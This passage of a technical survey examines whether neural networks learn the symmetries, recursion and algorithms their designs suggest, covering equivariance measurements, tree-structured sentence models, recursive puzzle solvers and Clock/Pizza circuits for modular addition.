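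Both results can be right, because training pushes every good classifier towards an output that ignores small shifts, while the layers in between can behave differently. Matching channels one by one also gives higher scores to networks that keep each feature in its own channel, so a network that spreads a feature over many channels can score badly without having lost any information.

### Newer measurements of image models

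*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) avoids matching single channels. It gives a layer a high equivariance score if some linear change of basis makes the layer's spatial patterns for the original and transformed images correlate strongly. The paper tests pretrained models on images transformed by small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the convolutional network ResNet-101, the score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In the transformer ViT-B/16, it started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47. The convolutional network therefore scores much higher in the early layers but only slightly higher at the end, which fits both of the older results. However, this is only one transformer, and the measurement leaves out its class token, the extra position that such models usually use to produce their answer.

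Training also changed these scores. Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, raised the score in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 from about 0.45 to 0.62. Removing the transformer's positional encodings, the numbers that mark where each patch came from, makes the design more symmetric because nothing then distinguishes one patch position from another. But the average score fell from 0.56 to 0.47 when the encodings were removed, presumably because the weights had adapted to them.

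All these measures assume a particular way that the hidden features ought to transform. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that relying on this assumption can go badly wrong. They computed a normalised local equivariance error for four networks on two-dimensional point clouds, including one exactly equivariant by design. Their own measure, based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), instead compares the similarities among a batch of inputs before and after rotation. These similarities stay the same if the features merely rotate, so the measure doesn't require specifying which rotation to expect.

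| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained with augmentation | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, trained without augmentation | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The older measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last, because its features transform in a way the measure does not account for. It ranks the untrained network first, because that network's output hardly changes with its input. This problem does not invalidate the 2022 comparison of classifiers, where the expected behaviour of the output is known, but it makes measurements inside a network less trustworthy. Schlesinger and colleagues also find that the score of Lin and colleagues misses equivariance when a rotation mixes channels as well as moving positions.

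CKA is also an imperfect measure of equivariance. A value of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for equivariance under a rotation of the features, and damage from aliasing barely affects it. By this measure, augmentation made the last layer more equivariant on most of the tasks tested. The exception was adding colour to grey images, possibly because colour depends more on texture than on position.

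### Learning rotations from rotated examples

Molecules are a cleaner test than photographs. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms and leaves its energy unchanged, and there is no image border and usually no pixel grid to break this symmetry. A designer can build the symmetry into the network or train an ordinary network on randomly rotated examples.

How much accuracy does the ordinary network lose by being imperfectly symmetric? Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, answer this with a decomposition of the loss. Rotate the molecule, run the network, and rotate the output back to get a prediction Z. An equivariant network gives the same Z for every rotation. For any other network, let μ be the average of Z over all rotations, and let y be the correct answer. Then

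‖Z − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + ‖Z − μ‖² + 2(Z − μ)·(μ − y)

The last term averages to zero over rotations because Z − μ does. The mean squared error is therefore the squared error of the averaged prediction plus the spread of the predictions around it, and only the spread comes from imperfect equivariance.

For example, suppose the correct value is 10, and the predictions from two orientations are 11 and 13 after being rotated back. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction is 12, which has a squared error of 4, and the variance of the two predictions is 1. Imperfect equivariance therefore accounts for 1 of the 5 units of loss, or 20%.

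Shen and colleagues tracked this percentage on held-out data for three models: one that predicts forces on atoms, one that generates protein backbones, and one that removes noise from three-dimensional grids of atomic density. It fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For the force model, it fell to about 0.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 examples. The early drop also occurred when they changed the model size, and even with 500 training examples. They attribute it to equivariance being the easier part of the task. The loss surface for the spread was much smoother than the surface for the main error, and its condition number, which measures how unevenly the surface curves, was 1,000 times lower.

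The percentage of squared error that came from orientation did not always stay low. In the force model it rose from 0.1% to 0.3% because the main error kept shrinking while the spread levelled off. With only 500 or 5,000 examples, the spread itself grew during training. In the protein model, the percentage was still about 6% at one noise level after a million steps. These figures look small partly because they refer to squared error. If 2% of the squared error comes from orientation, the typical orientation error is about 14% as large as the typical total error, since √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

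### How an unconstrained network represents rotations

A network can produce nearly equivariant outputs without equivariant layers. The Point-Edge Transformer (PET), a model of atomic systems, has no built-in rotation symmetry. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, trained a PET for 2,000 passes over a varied set of materials and molecules. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stress.

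Domina and colleagues also measured how much of each layer's internal activity belongs to each irreducible representation of the rotation group. These representations are the basic types into which any quantity that responds to rotations can be split. A scalar such as energy stays fixed when the molecule rotates, a vector such as a force turns with it, and higher-order types vary with direction in more complicated ways.

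At random initialisation, the scalar type dominated whatever the network was supposed to predict. Around the twentieth pass, the force output changed abruptly as its scalar part dropped, its vector part became dominant, and higher-order components appeared. The second-order part of the stress emerged only around the two-hundredth pass. Training produced these types at different times, even though the architecture had no separate channels for them.

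The types are not neatly separated inside the network. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) describe last-layer features that contain far more types than the output needs, and a final linear map that selects the right one. An equivariant architecture instead assigns each feature a type in advance. Two models can therefore have almost the same symmetry in their outputs but organise their features quite differently.

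Abbott and colleagues could reduce the remaining equivariance error but not remove it. Larger networks were more accurate and more equivariant. Giving each type its own final layers cut the equivariance error by 13 to 25% in the larger models of magnetic shielding, a quantity used in interpreting NMR measurements. Averaging N separately trained networks reduced it roughly in proportion to 1/√N. For high-order parts of the electron density, even the largest model's equivariance error was at least half as large as the error that remained after averaging over orientations.

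For one molecule, 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, the agreement between the predicted and reference Raman spectra ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, depending only on how the molecule was oriented. But averaging over orientations brought the spectrum no closer to the reference, so the leftover asymmetry is probably not what causes the error. More likely, the training set covers such molecules poorly, and this causes both the error and the sensitivity to orientation.

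### Exactness, and what it costs

Models with rotational symmetry built in obeyed it more closely than models trained on rotated examples. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models that predict the energies of and forces on atoms. They rotated small clusters of atoms and checked whether the energy stayed the same and the forces turned with the cluster. They scored a deviation d from exact symmetry as exp(−d/λ), where λ sets the strictness of the test.

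Model families with built-in rotation symmetry, such as MACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000. PET, ORB and AllScAIP, which have to learn it, scored close to 0. These scores exaggerate the difference because the scale for symmetry errors is λ = 0.001, so a deviation of just 0.01 scores e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. A score near zero shows that the learned symmetry is inexact but gives little indication of how inexact. Many of the models also calculate at lower numerical precision, which reduces their scores somewhat on the strictest tests.

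The study also shows that a design guarantees only the symmetries built into it. DPA-4-Pro, one of the designs that build in rotations but not reflections, scored 0.99 on rotations but 0.04 on a test that only mirror symmetry could guarantee a model passes. A model that fails this test predicts a small shear stress where none is physically possible, and in a long simulation that stress slowly distorts the angles of a crystal. Averaging the prediction over the structure and its inverted copy removes the error but doubles the computation needed to run the model.

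Networks built to be exactly symmetric can be less expressive as well as slower. Equivariant networks often limit the order of the rotation types they carry, because the computation required grows quickly with the order. Abbott and colleagues fitted such networks, MACE models, to a quantum-mechanical property of gold that has components up to order six. Whatever their weights, the models could not fit components whose order was too high for the truncated features. This restriction comes from the truncation, not from the symmetry, and PET does not have it.

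### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

If a large enough network can learn the symmetry, the advantage of building it in might disappear with more data and computation. Two studies have measured this by fitting the test loss L to a formula in the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The constant E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. A larger exponent α or β means the loss falls faster as the model or dataset grows.

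*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how colliding rigid objects move. The ordinary model needed more data, but data augmentation closed that gap when the model made enough passes over the dataset. When data was practically unlimited, the equivariant model was better by a similar factor at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. These budgets count idealised operations, and real training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten.

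Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular examples:

| Network | How it handles rotations | α (parameters) | β (data) | Exponent for computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | no constraint | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | carries vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
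| GemNet-OC | uses distances and angles | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | carries higher-order types | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

With ten times the computation, the ordinary network's loss falls by about 28% and eSEN's by about 60%. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

The two studies' results for parameters conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report larger values of α for equivariant networks, while Brehmer and colleagues report a larger value for the unconstrained one. The tasks are too different to say which result is typical. The networks in the table also differ in more than symmetry; GemNet-OC, for instance, combines information from four atoms in each message. All three constrained designs respect rotations, yet their parameter exponents range from 0.39 to 0.82, so rotation symmetry alone cannot explain most of the spread.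 How richly a design represents geometry seems to matter at least as much.

Asymmetric outputs are also unlikely to be the reason the ordinary network falls behind. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, removing all the asymmetry would usually have lowered the loss by only a few per cent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged the ordinary network's predictions over several rotations, which removes part of the asymmetry. This lowered the loss by a constant factor but did not change the scaling exponent. If building in geometry improves scaling, it probably does so by making the main prediction task easier to learn.

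### Predicting a trained network's symmetry from its design

A network designed to be exactly equivariant keeps that symmetry after training, up to rounding error, but only if its operations as programmed, including padding and downsampling, are equivariant too. M3GNet, one of the 64 atomic models, should by design pass a test that describes the same crystal in different ways, but it scored only 0.29. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect that the cause is the code that lists neighbouring atoms.

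Designers can test for such a guarantee before training. *REViT-v2* (2026), which presents a vision transformer designed to be equivariant to rotations and reflections, reports the equivariance error on 1,024 ImageNet images with random weights, so that the result reflects the design and not anything learned. A clear error means the guarantee is missing. The size of that error does not predict the size after training, because training can increase or decrease it. Kayhan and van Gemert found that training extended the reach of the border effect, while augmentation usually reduces the errors of unconstrained networks.

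When an architecture doesn't guarantee exact equivariance, the training data and method are often better predictors of a trained network's equivariance than the architecture is, and the prediction holds only for inputs like those in training. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images of tissue and retinas. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

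## Does a recursive design make a network learn a recursive procedure?

Researchers can test a network for symmetry by transforming an input and comparing the outputs. Recursion is harder to test because it concerns how the network arrives at its output. A tree-structured network applies one trained rule at every node of a tree, as a fold does, whatever its weights. But the trained rule may not use the tree as the designer intended. Researchers have tested this by replacing the designed structure with an arbitrary one, or removing it, and checking whether performance drops.

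### Sentence networks with the wrong trees

In the 2010s, researchers who wanted networks to use grammar often built them around parse trees, which group the words of a sentence into phrases. In "I saw the man with the telescope", one tree groups "with the telescope" with "the man", so the man has the telescope. Another groups it with "saw the man", so the speaker looked through the telescope. A tree LSTM, the usual design, starts with a vector for each word. A trained rule merges neighbouring vectors in the order given by the tree, until one vector represents the whole sentence. These networks often outperformed ordinary recurrent networks, and their use of grammar seemed the obvious explanation.

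Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, kept the network and changed the trees. Balanced trees split the sentence in half again and again. Right-branching trees start from the last two words and add the earlier ones one at a time. Neither takes any account of grammar. The study also included trees that the network chose for itself during training. These are the scores on four of its ten tasks:

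| Task | Parse trees | Balanced | Right-branching | Chosen by the network | No tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the relation between two nouns (accuracy, %) | 68.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy, %) | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| English–Chinese translation (BLEU) | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the input sentence (BLEU) | 72.9 | 76.0 | 80.4 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

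BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, and higher scores are better. In all five versions, a recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector carries some context before any merging. On each of the ten tasks, at least one kind of tree without grammar beat the parse trees or came within 0.1 points of them.

Shi and colleagues explain the results by how many merges separate each word from the final vector. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word passes through five merges, while in a right-branching tree the last word passes through 31. When they generated random trees and gradually made them shallower, performance tended to rise on all three tasks. Right-branching trees are deep, but they put the first words of the sentence closest to the final vector. That helps a network that generates its output from left to right, because an early mistake makes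 the rest worse. So the tree design improved performance, but mostly for reasons unrelated to grammar.

In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) studied the trees that networks learn on their own. They trained the networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from varied sources. One tree network scored 68.2% with either balanced trees or trees from a conventional parser, and 68.0% with random trees. An ordinary recurrent network scored 69.1%.

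The best model, ST-Gumbel, built its own trees and scored 69.5%. Its trees resembled the parser's no more than random trees did, and separate training runs often produced different trees for the same sentence. It joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, even when they didn't form a phrase, as in "Kings frequently". Another model, RL-SPINN, could build any binary tree but learned to attach each new word to everything before it, which makes a tree network roughly equivalent to an ordinary recurrent one.

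Grammar may still be useful to a network despite these scores. Many entailment questions may be answerable without it, and Shi and colleagues point to evidence that recurrent networks learn some syntax from their tasks anyway. A better test would use sentences whose grammar determines the answer.

### A task where the correct tree mattered

Turning a statement into a question is such a task. To make a question from "My cats who don't hunt do sleep", an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause and gets "Do my cats who don't hunt sleep?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on how the sentence divides into clauses. A simpler linear rule, which depends only on word order, would move the first auxiliary and give "Don't my cats who hunt do sleep?" Both rules move "do" in "My cats do chase the dogs that don't bark".

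McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks only on questions for which the two rules agree, and then tested them on sentences for which they differ. They did the same with a task in which the network puts a past-tense sentence into the present. In "The cat near the dogs slept", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "cat" and gives "sleeps", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "dogs". The table gives the share of test sentences on which the networks followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 training runs:

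| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Recurrent network, with brackets in the text marking the parse | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree network with right-branching trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree network with correct parse trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

This is strong evidence that a recursive design can influence which rule a network learns. It was not enough to give the recurrent network the same grammatical information in the form of brackets, or to give the tree network the same kind of recursion over right-branching trees. The successful network needed the correct trees built into its computation, and it did not have to discover them, because the researchers supplied a parse of every sentence.

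Even so, the trees did not force the network to follow the hierarchical rule. When McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained the tree network on data that fitted only the linear rule, it learned that rule with 100% accuracy on questions and 99% on tense. The same architecture can therefore implement either rule, depending on its weights. When the data fitted both rules, the tree structure made training much more likely to find weights for the hierarchical one.

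Design features unrelated to grammar also affected the scores. Keeping the internal memory values of one recurrent network, the LSTM, within a fixed range raised its score on questions from 0.05 to 0.43. Another recurrent design scored between 0.17 and 0.90 on questions, depending only on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. A network designed to form trees implicitly, without being given any, scored 0.05 on both tasks.

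### Transformers that learned the hierarchical rule anyway

The 2020 study suggested that a network might need syntactic structure in its architecture to generalise as people do. An ordinary transformer has no such structure, and in early tests on these tasks, transformers also tended to follow the linear rule. But training in those tests ended once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off.

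In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for longer than earlier studies had. On datasets where those studies had reported under 20% accuracy on the new kinds of sentence, average accuracy reached 80%, and some runs became almost perfect. They called this structural grokking, after grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to generalise. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) explains that in structural grokking the network instead moves from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

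Murty and colleagues tried transformers with two to ten layers, and those of intermediate depth switched to the hierarchical rule most often. They also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate what each transformer did internally, and the approximation was closest at the depths where the transformers generalised best. So these transformers had learned to compute in a roughly tree-like way, although their design contains no trees.

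The training objective may matter even more. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of the statement and of the question that follows it. In sequence-to-sequence training, which the 2020 study used, only errors in the question count towards the loss. Language modelling was the only objective that consistently led to hierarchical generalisation, though not in every run. Its average accuracy on English questions was about 75%.

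A recurrent network learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained on language modelling, but not with sequence-to-sequence training. Ahuja and colleagues also kept the same transformer network but left errors in the statement out of the loss. The best average on English questions, over a range of depths and widths, was then 60%, but on two other tasks some settings did as well as full language modelling.

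Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting the statement helps with forming the question because a hierarchical grammar is often the simplest account of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for moving one word. They compared grammars on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically on the datasets where the hierarchical grammar scored better, and failed to do so in a case where it didn't.

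A single trained transformer can even contain both rules. Partway through training, when a network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test questions, Ahuja and colleagues removed some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule, and removing a different set left one that never did. They could find both kinds of subnetwork for most of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the linear rule.

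Some designs still help. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) adds stacks, memories suited to nested structure, to several kinds of network. Transformers with one type of stack did better than the plain transformer on every task except English question formation. But on one version of the tense task, even the best stack transformer was biased toward the linear rule.

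### Two levels of recursion for solving puzzles

Recursion returned to prominence in 2025 with small networks that solve puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples. An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

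HRM has two modules, a fast one for details and a slow one meant for planning. Each keeps a state, z_L for the fast module and z_H for the slow one. If x stands for the encoded puzzle, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), several times in a row
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

A few such cycles produce a draft answer. An outer loop then repeats the process from the current states, up to 16 times. HRM repeatedly revises an answer to the whole puzzle, whereas a fold over a list or tree works through its input part by part.

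The HRM paper reports 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and credits the hierarchy for the model's performance. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested both claims in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. Part of that difference may be because HRM does more computation with the same number of parameters.

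The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one beat a network trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

For each ARC-AGI puzzle, HRM receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the example pairs. Training has to store the transformation in the weights and link it to that number, so HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs of the 400 puzzles used for testing, it still scored 31%, so most of its performance came from learning those particular transformations rather than a general procedure.

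*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, applied repeatedly. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It also repeats its steps more often than HRM does. On ARC-AGI, TRM uses three cycles of four fast steps and HRM uses two cycles of two, according to the settings in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026). Comparing the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hierarchy, but TRM's results show that a strong score doesn't require one. TRM depends on identification numbers as heavily as HRM does. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing the correct number with a blank or random one reduced TRM's accuracy to zero.

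In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a recurrent transformer with only one state solved slightly more very hard Sudoku puzzles than HRM did. Networks that did not revise their answers got over 30 of the 81 cells wrong. The task therefore required repetition but not a second level.

They also tested whether the two states do the jobs their names suggest. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Setting it to zero lowered accuracy by 7 points at the first step and 26 at the last, while preventing the fast state from updating made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state held the route. Replacing it at any step from the fourth onward with the fast state from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Swapping the slow state instead had little effect until the final step. The architecture specifies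 how often each state updates, but what each state held depended on the task.

### Symbolic structure that nobody designed

If a network can learn a hierarchical rule without a tree in its design, its internal vectors may also have structure that the design doesn't mention. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a specific form of this idea. They treat a list or sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "first" or "subject". If fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role, the whole structure is encoded as

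W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The matrix W then stretches and rotates the result, and the vector b shifts it.

The roles record the order of the letters. Suppose the letter B is the number 2 and E is the number 5. Without roles, adding them gives 7 for both BE and EB. If the role "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1), BE becomes 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1) = (2, 5), and EB becomes (5, 2).

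Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a trained network. The researchers choose a set of roles and fit the vectors in the equation so that its output matches the network's own encodings as closely as possible. They then feed that output to the rest of the network in place of the encodings and count how often the network still gives the right answer.

They first tried this on four kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers, which they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When the roles counted positions from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other.

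The task influenced which roles worked. Positions counted from the left generally suited networks that copied lists, and positions counted from the right suited those that reversed them. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, so their original order didn't matter, an equation that ignored position also worked well. The networks could have encoded position for every task, but they encoded it in the form each task needed.

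The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. In all 25 layers, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the parts of each problem that varied. With roles tailored to each task, such as "adjective modifying the direct object", accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

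McCoy and colleagues also edited the vectors directly. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" describing the object and added the term for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time, so it does use this structure. For most networks, the equation also worked for filler-role pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This suggests that the networks combine words with positions systematically instead of storing each pair separately.

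This is good evidence for learned structure, but not yet for recursion. The researchers chose the roles by hand, and a successful set can contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. They tested only single words, numbers or letters as fillers, although the equation also allows a filler to be a whole structure, such as a clause inside another clause. When they analysed how seven language models encode a sentence at its final full stop, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar.

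DISCOVER also describes the vectors without explaining how the network computes them. A recursive procedure would apply the same operation at every level of nesting, including levels deeper than any in the training data. A network could instead have learned a separate slot for each position in that data. Earlier studies found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic encodings only for combinations that occur in their training data.

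## What decides which algorithm a network learns for modular addition?

The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied had learned structure that their architectures do not specify. To find where such structure comes from, researchers use tasks small enough to list every possible input, and the one they know best is modular addition. A network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 8 + 6 gives 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. Experiments often use p = 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs. Researchers usually train the network on most of these pairs and test it on the rest.

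### The cyclic group comes from the answers

The network does not receive the numbers as quantities. Each number is a token with its own embedding, a vector that starts out random and that training adjusts. After training, the embeddings often contain pairs of coordinates of the form

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

The numbers 0 to p − 1 lie on a circle with p places, and adding 1 moves k places round it. The integer k is the circle's frequency, and a network usually has several circles with different frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" and lists seven studies that report it. The frequencies correspond to the irreducible representations of the cyclic group formed by these numbers under addition modulo p.

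The architecture does not encode the group structure of modular addition. It treats the 59 tokens as interchangeable, so if someone renamed them at random before training, the network would learn just as well and place the new names on circles in the corresponding order. Only the correct answers in the training data distinguish one order from another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. The leading terms of the gradient depend on certain statistics of the training data, which for modular addition are cyclic shifts. The Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, separates these shifts into nearly independent parts, one for each frequency.

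Training on different answers leads to a different arrangement of the numbers. In multiplication modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents, so multiplication is also addition on a circle, but with the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this order to analyse a transformer trained on modular multiplication. An earlier study had looked for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order and reported that all frequencies were present, with no clear pattern.

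### Two ways to add on a circle

Circular embeddings don't determine how the network adds. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Clock, a procedure that Nanda and colleagues had already found in small transformers, and a new one, the Pizza.

Take 8 + 6 modulo 12, with k = 1, so that each step is 30°. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. A network has only the coordinates to work with, so it uses the identities

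cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v
sin(u + v) = sin u · cos v + cos u · sin v

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0), so the identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and picks the highest:

Clock: Q(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two embeddings, here (−0.75, −0.43). This point lies inside the circle, in the direction 210°. Other pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 1 + 1, for example, the midpoint is at 30°, exactly opposite. Doubling either angle gives 60°, so the network can find the answer from the line. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when a and b are further apart on the circle, and the logits shrink with it:

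Pizza: Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the only difference between the formulas. It can be large, small or zero:

| Question | Angles | Midpoint | Clock logit for correct answer | Pizza logit for correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 30°, 30° | at distance 1 from the centre | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 240°, 180° | at distance 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 210°, 30° | at the centre | 1 | 0 |

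In the last row, every candidate gets a Pizza logit of 0, so the network cannot distinguish 7 + 1 from 8 + 2 or 9 + 3. A second circle with twice the frequency can fix this. On that circle, 7 and 1 are both at 60°. The opposite direction, 240°, is the position of 8 on the first circle. Zhong and colleagues found such circles in a trained network. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem.

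The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and ReLU provides those, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. With many neurons it can do better. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, show that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle:

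∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

A substitution experiment supports the idea that the network relies on the absolute-value part of ReLU. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with |x|, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used x³ instead, which has no even part, accuracy fell to 3.6%, about what guessing would achieve for p = 23.

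### Attention strength and network width

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on the same task with p = 59. Model A had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight, and Model B had ordinary attention. They used two measures to tell the procedures apart:

- Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a logit of small changes to a's embedding with the effect of the same changes to b's. The Pizza treats the two embeddings alike, so it scores close to 100%. The Clock generally doesn't.
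- Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct logits vary among questions with the same a − b and among all questions. It is low for the Pizza, whose logits depend on a − b.

Model A scored 99.4% on the first measure and 0.17 on the second, while Model B scored 33.4% and 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

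They then trained many networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. The change between the two was sharp, and it came at a higher share of ordinary attention in wider networks. They attribute this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than attention.

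These tendencies have exceptions. A network with a width of 1,024 and fully ordinary attention met the criteria for a Pizza, though it took several tries to get one. Some networks seemed to combine both procedures, and many had no clean circles. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

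### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that despite such small changes, all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem and differ mostly in the details. If they instead use different algorithms, researchers may have to work out each network from scratch.

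The exact Chinese remainder theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 share no factor greater than 1, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine a number modulo 12. For 8 + 6, both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the only number from 0 to 11 in both cosets.

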